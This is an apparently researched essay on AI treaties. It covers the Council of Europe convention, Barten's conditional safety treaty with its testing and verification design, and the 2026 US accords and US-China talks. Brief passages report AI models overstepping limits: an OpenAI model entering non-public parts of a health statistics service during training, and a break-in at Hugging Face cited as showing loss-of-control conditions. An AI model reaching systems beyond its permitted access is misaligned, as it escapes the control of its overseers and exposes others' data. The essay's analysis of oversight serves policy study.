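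A military system that selects targets is outside the convention whether an army or a contractor builds it. The negotiators had little room to include such systems because the Council's founding statute excludes national defence from its work. The laws of war still apply to the weapon. If the manufacturer sells the same image recognition software to an ordinary police force, the convention covers the police force's use of it. By contrast, Miotti's proposed treaty, which would cap compute, expressly includes military AI because a model that escapes human control would be no safer if it belonged to an army.

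### Oversight without inspectors

Most articles require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws on discrimination and data protection are good enough can keep them and add nothing. Under the explanatory report, guidance, circulars and other measures with no legal force also count. The report states that the convention is meant only to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

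The duty to manage risks is more specific. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to keep monitoring them once a system is in use. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. This does not require a ban, because it concerns only uses that the party itself considers incompatible with those values, and the party can choose another appropriate measure instead. The article also applies to uses rather than models, so a government might ban live facial recognition in public places under it but would have no particular reason to stop a large training run.

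Each party must set up or choose at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and money to do the job. This is probably the convention's strongest requirement, because a well-funded regulator can investigate a benefits office in ways that a committee in Strasbourg could not. But the government that the body oversees also decides which powers it needs and funds it.

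Each party to the convention must report to the others within two years of joining and at intervals after that. A Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives, discusses problems, makes recommendations and can propose amendments. If one party accuses another of breaking the convention, the two must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference.

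Nobody can inspect or punish a party under the convention. If a party let its police use a discriminatory system and ignored every complaint, the others could criticise it in the Conference and recommend changes, but they could do nothing more under the convention. The European Court of Human Rights doesn't rule on breaches of this convention. The victims could still go to that court under the European Convention on Human Rights, but only if they lived under a government bound by that older treaty, which rules out people in the United States or Japan. A party can also leave the AI convention with a little over three months' notice.

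Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms may improve a treaty's results, which is discouraging because this convention has almost none. It might still influence national laws. The Council's 1981 convention on personal data also began with weak international supervision, yet more than fifty states have joined it, including several in Latin America and Africa, and many have written its principles into their own laws. Such influence takes decades, however, and works better for rules that governments don't much mind following.

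### The price of American participation

Critics objected most to the exemptions and to the choice the treaty gives countries over private firms. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who contributed to the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the treaty had become a watered-down set of broad principles. She called it a double standard to examine companies less closely than public bodies. Companies build nearly all the leading models and make many of the decisions that affect people's lives, such as whom to hire or lend to, so weaker scrutiny of them is a large gap even for a treaty only about human rights.

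The explanatory report justifies the flexibility by citing the parties' different legal systems and the many ways people use AI. The flexibility was also meant to attract as many signatures as possible, including some from outside Europe. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Letting each party choose solved a problem for both. The Commission needed a text that would not conflict with the AI Act. The United States had no comparable federal law, and a president who promised to apply detailed rules to American companies would have needed Congress to pass one.

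In its release on the signing, which Publicnow (2024) reposted, the American government praised a shared baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and did not present the treaty as a set of rules for companies.

So far, the compromise has brought in signatures but few binding commitments. Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed it (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none of the five has ratified it. The EU has ratified it and chose to apply the rules to private firms, though it could have taken the lighter option. A stricter treaty might therefore have lost several signatures without binding fewer governments today. The compromise could still succeed if Japan or Canada ratifies, and according to the explanatory report, parties that choose the lighter option are expected to develop their approach over time.

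### Signatures and ratifications

The convention's 21 signatories are 15 members of the Council of Europe, five non-member states and the EU. Ten signed on the first day, including Britain, the EU and the United States. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

Two signatories have ratified the convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, October 2026). The Council of Europe's list for November contains no further ratifications.

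Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. Three more ratifications are needed, at least two of them from member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if three governments had ratified it in early December 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

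At least three of the Council of Europe's 46 member states must ratify the convention before it can enter into force, but the 27 that belong to the EU may not be able to. None of them has signed. The convention is open to them, and one article sets out how parties that belong to the EU should deal with each other. The obstacle is probably EU law, under which only the Union can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules, such as the AI Act. When the European Parliament (2026) consented to ratification by the EU, the request before it relied on the Union's powers over the internal market, which are also the main legal basis of the AI Act. If EU countries stay out, the remaining ratifications will have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey, but only one has ratified.

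The delay is not unusual. The Council's convention on cybercrime, which also required five ratifications, three of them from member states, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. By December 2026, the AI convention had been open for 27 months. Countries outside Europe have also joined the cybercrime convention, including the United States, which ratified it in 2006, and Kazakhstan, which joined in October 2026.

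GPPi's study concludes that the AI convention's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe also ratify it. American ratification looks unlikely. The Biden administration signed the convention, but the Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on any framework for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the United States was still talking to allies about joint responses to certain national security threats, which the convention lets governments exclude. The administration is not known to have commented on the convention itself. It could announce that it doesn't intend to ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, but in October 2026 the American signature was still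 on the register.

China can't sign the convention, because only the Council's member states, the EU and the non-member states that helped negotiate the text can. Once the convention is in force, the Council could invite China to join, but every existing party would have to agree.

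## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024 to 2026

The Council of Europe's convention exempts most AI research, and China can't sign it. In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty that would regulate research directly and would need both China and the United States to join. Otto Barten, an engineer who co-founded the Observatory in 2021, described the proposal in Time. Governments would promise now to stop any potentially unsafe training in their countries if AI ever came dangerously close to loss of control. Until then, companies could continue training.

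### If-then commitments

The idea builds on a 2024 paper in *Science*, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended "if-then commitments". In such a commitment, a developer or government names a dangerous ability in advance and promises to take certain steps if tests find it. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model without safeguards that prevent this.

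Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies of this kind. In Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), a transcribed interview with the London Futurists podcast, Barten called it "a little bit unclear" what the companies commit to. The companies also judge their own models and can rewrite their policies. Barten's treaty would make such commitments binding on states and have public bodies judge the models.

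Barten thought governments would accept this more easily than the immediate pause PauseAI wants, because AI as capable as people may still be far off and today's AI is useful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. A government that agrees with LeCun could still sign, because it expects AI will never meet the condition. Barten opposed waiting because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could shorten the remaining work to a few months of training, which is too little time for governments to negotiate a treaty.

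In the interview Barten went further and said that sceptics have "no rational reason" to refuse. That is too strong, because a sceptical government would have to pay for audits and open its data centres to foreign inspectors from the day the treaty took effect. It would also risk an overcautious ruling against a harmless model.

Some readers objected online that the plan lets companies race to the brink in the hope that they can then stop. In 2024 Barten could answer that all existing AI was far below the danger level. That answer has been weaker since September 2026, when Bengio said of the break-in at Hugging Face that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. If Bengio is right, any governments that had signed the treaty in 2024 might already have to decide whether to order a halt.

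### From a compute threshold to a pause

Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, published the full design in March 2025. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it when necessary. The threshold could then keep pace with better algorithms, but a government would have to sign without knowing which of its companies the treaty would affect.

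If a company rented chips for a training run above the threshold, the cloud provider would have to check who the customer was and report how much compute it used. Public testers would examine the unfinished model during training, at intervals approved by the institutes. Ordinary users have only "black-box" access, meaning they can type requests and read the answers. The testers would get deeper access, which could extend to reading the model's internal numerical values and retraining it to bring out hidden abilities.

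Testing before release matters because models can cause trouble before they are released. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and governance. Security matters because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and run it without any regulator's oversight. The governance audit would cover emergency plans and "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for whether an organisation puts safety first in practice. International Atomic Energy Agency teams assess safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff.

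If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must make the company pause. Scholefield and colleagues don't exempt any laboratory, even an international one. They don't set a penalty for a state that refuses, or say whether one institute's finding is enough to stop a model.

### How much risk is acceptable?

In Time, Barten suggested that companies could still develop general AI if they showed that a model's risk of loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", or 1 in 50,000, which he called the threshold that people accept for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American reactor standard five times as high, 0.01% a year, and do not set a number for AI.

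The American standard also concerns damage to a reactor's core, which may not harm anyone outside the plant. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and later studies found no clear effect on public health. Barten thinks losing control of AI could end in human extinction, so a limit borrowed from reactors is lenient for AI.

Small risks also add up across models. If *n* models each have a yearly risk *p*, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control within *t* years is

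1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

| Yearly risk per model | 50 models, one year | 50 models, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% (Time) | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.01% (reactor standard) | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Fifty is realistic, since at least that many models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Fifty models at Barten's limit would carry a 9.5% risk over a century. In the interview, Barten cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI poses roughly a one in ten existential risk over the next hundred years. The limit could therefore permit about as much risk as the treaty is supposed to prevent. A regulator would do better to cap the total risk and divide it among the models. If the total for all fifty were 0.002% a year, each could have a yearly risk of only 1 in 2.5 million.

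Assuming that models fail independently is a simplification. Models that share a flaw might fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one fails in a given year. But testers who share a method might underestimate every model's risk. If the true risks were ten times the estimates, the 20-year figure at Barten's limit would be 18%.

Nobody could confirm such a low risk just by watching for failures. As a rule of thumb, after *N* model-years without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 3/*N*. Confirming a yearly risk below 0.002% would therefore take 150,000 model-years without a failure, or 3,000 years with fifty models. Reactor engineers instead calculate risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI researchers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model.

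### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

The treaty's trigger depends on the kind of tests that the British institute says cannot certify a system as safe. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can foresee every way AI might cause harm.

Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model probably won't help a bioterrorist if it can't answer difficult questions about pathogens. But he doesn't think answering them necessarily makes a model dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than answers. He would prefer tests that could persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. It is hard to see how anyone could run such a trial for loss of control.

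Much therefore depends on the burden of proof, and the proposal is inconsistent about it. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they would require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. If the tests are inconclusive, training stops under the first rule and continues under the second. The first rule could amount to the immediate pause that Barten wanted to avoid, while the second might allow a dangerous model's training to continue.

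The designers' main answer to weak tests is the safety case, in which a developer lists the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is below a set maximum. For a weak model, the developer may simply argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. That argument fails for stronger models, and the developer may eventually need mathematical proofs that nobody yet knows how to produce. By March 2025 the British institute had published one sketch of a safety case, about cyberattacks. Outsiders can criticise a written argument more easily than a test score, but its strength still depends on the evidence.

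Barten also argues that the institutes are independent of the companies because they are public. But each institute answers to a government with a stake in the AI race. An American institute that stopped an American model would help Chinese competitors unless its Chinese counterpart was equally strict. Deep testing also exposes secrets, so an institute may be able to do it only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. The US government, for example, would have to trust the Chinese institute's findings about a model that no American had examined.

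### Four kinds of verification

Barten's answer to this distrust is mutual verification, since countries that have signed will want to check on each other. Scholefield and colleagues group the methods into four kinds, listed here from the most feasible to the least:

- Customs and financial intelligence: officials trace chips through trade records and payments.
- Remote sensing: analysts find data centres from satellite and infrared images, and also look at energy use.
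- Inspections: inspectors visit data centres and developers, either routinely or because another state suspects a violation.
- Hardware-based verification: chips report their location or detect when someone has connected too many of them. This needs more research and might mean refitting or replacing chips already in use.

The conditional treaty may be easier to sign than a flat cap but harder to verify. The easier verification methods can locate chips, which helps enforce a cap because a country without enough chips can't exceed it. But they can't show what a model can do. Under the conditional treaty, governments would also need to know whether the other side had tested its models honestly, and satellites can't show that.

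Customs records also become less useful when a country makes its own chips. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Barten's proposal would control the supply chain further up, at the chip factories and the few firms that equip them.

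### What the safety institutes have become

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which arranges voluntary tests with companies and concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both still had the expertise the treaty needs, but neither could order a company to stop training.

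Barten's article lists China among the countries with an AI safety institute. Four months later, Scholefield and colleagues wrote that China had no official one, though five organisations together did similar work. In early 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present abroad as China's counterpart to these institutes, though it is a coalition rather than a government testing agency. The treaty would give the decision to pause to an international network of institutes. The nine countries and the EU that launched such a network in November 2024 did not include China, one of the two countries that Barten considers essential.

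### Reception and later work

Barten said in May 2025 that people who work on existential risk strongly supported some kind of treaty, though campaigners for an immediate pause disliked the condition. One reader of an online repost called the article's original title clickbait because it promised a solution, while the text left the crucial question to the institutes. The Observatory then changed the repost's title.

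The podcast's hosts doubted that governments would agree before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. They also pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread despite treaties, and that AI gets cheaper every year. Barten replied that imperfect treaties are better than none, but accepted that regulators probably couldn't control an individual building AI at home, which means the treaty would stop working if dangerous models ever became cheap enough to build that way.

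Politicians had told Barten that they wanted to help but couldn't sell the issue to their voters. In the Observatory's latest survey, 18% of people named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Barten saw some progress in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, under which companies define risk levels and plan what to do when a model reaches them. The final code came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to do so.

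Barten hoped to promote the treaty at the next AI summit, in India. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* also lists two planned research topics. The first is a possible framework convention on wider dangers such as mass unemployment, and the second is whether a well-behaved AI could defend people against a hostile one. If attackers have the advantage, a company that makes its own AI safe won't protect anyone from an unsafe AI built by someone else. The Observatory sees this as a reason to regulate every developer.

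### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and others called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines would ban certain uses or behaviours outright, whereas Barten's treaty would halt training only after an institute had assessed a model. The signatories included Hinton, Mary Robinson and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Semafor thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to adopt such rules.

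Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, with five weeks left, Guterres was still asking them to agree on a framework by the following year.

### The White House accord

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

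The companies agreed on dates in December. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The standards cover controls meant to, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

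Scholefield and colleagues would also use private auditors, but they want public bodies to test the models themselves. Under the accord, each company hires the auditor that monitors its models, and none of the published commitments requires a company to pause training. The accord also doesn't bind any company outside the six, including those in China. It could still give auditors experience that a later treaty would need.

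### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident. Barten's treaty, unlike the warning channel, is supposed to stop a dangerous model during training.

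Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to the conditional treaty, because the institutes could hardly accept each other's results without similar methods. But China's public summary didn't mention testing, as EconoTimes noted, and as of 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date for that month's session.

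Neither side is known to have proposed a limit on training. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Barten had hoped in 2024 that Trump's concern about AI would help the treaty, but one reader replied online that people around Trump saw AI's power mainly as a reason to beat China.

Trump and Xi agreed on something like a red line when they met in Shenzhen in November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent didn't explain what counts as a major operation or how either side would check, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would arguably meet the standard. Trump and Xi are due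 to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
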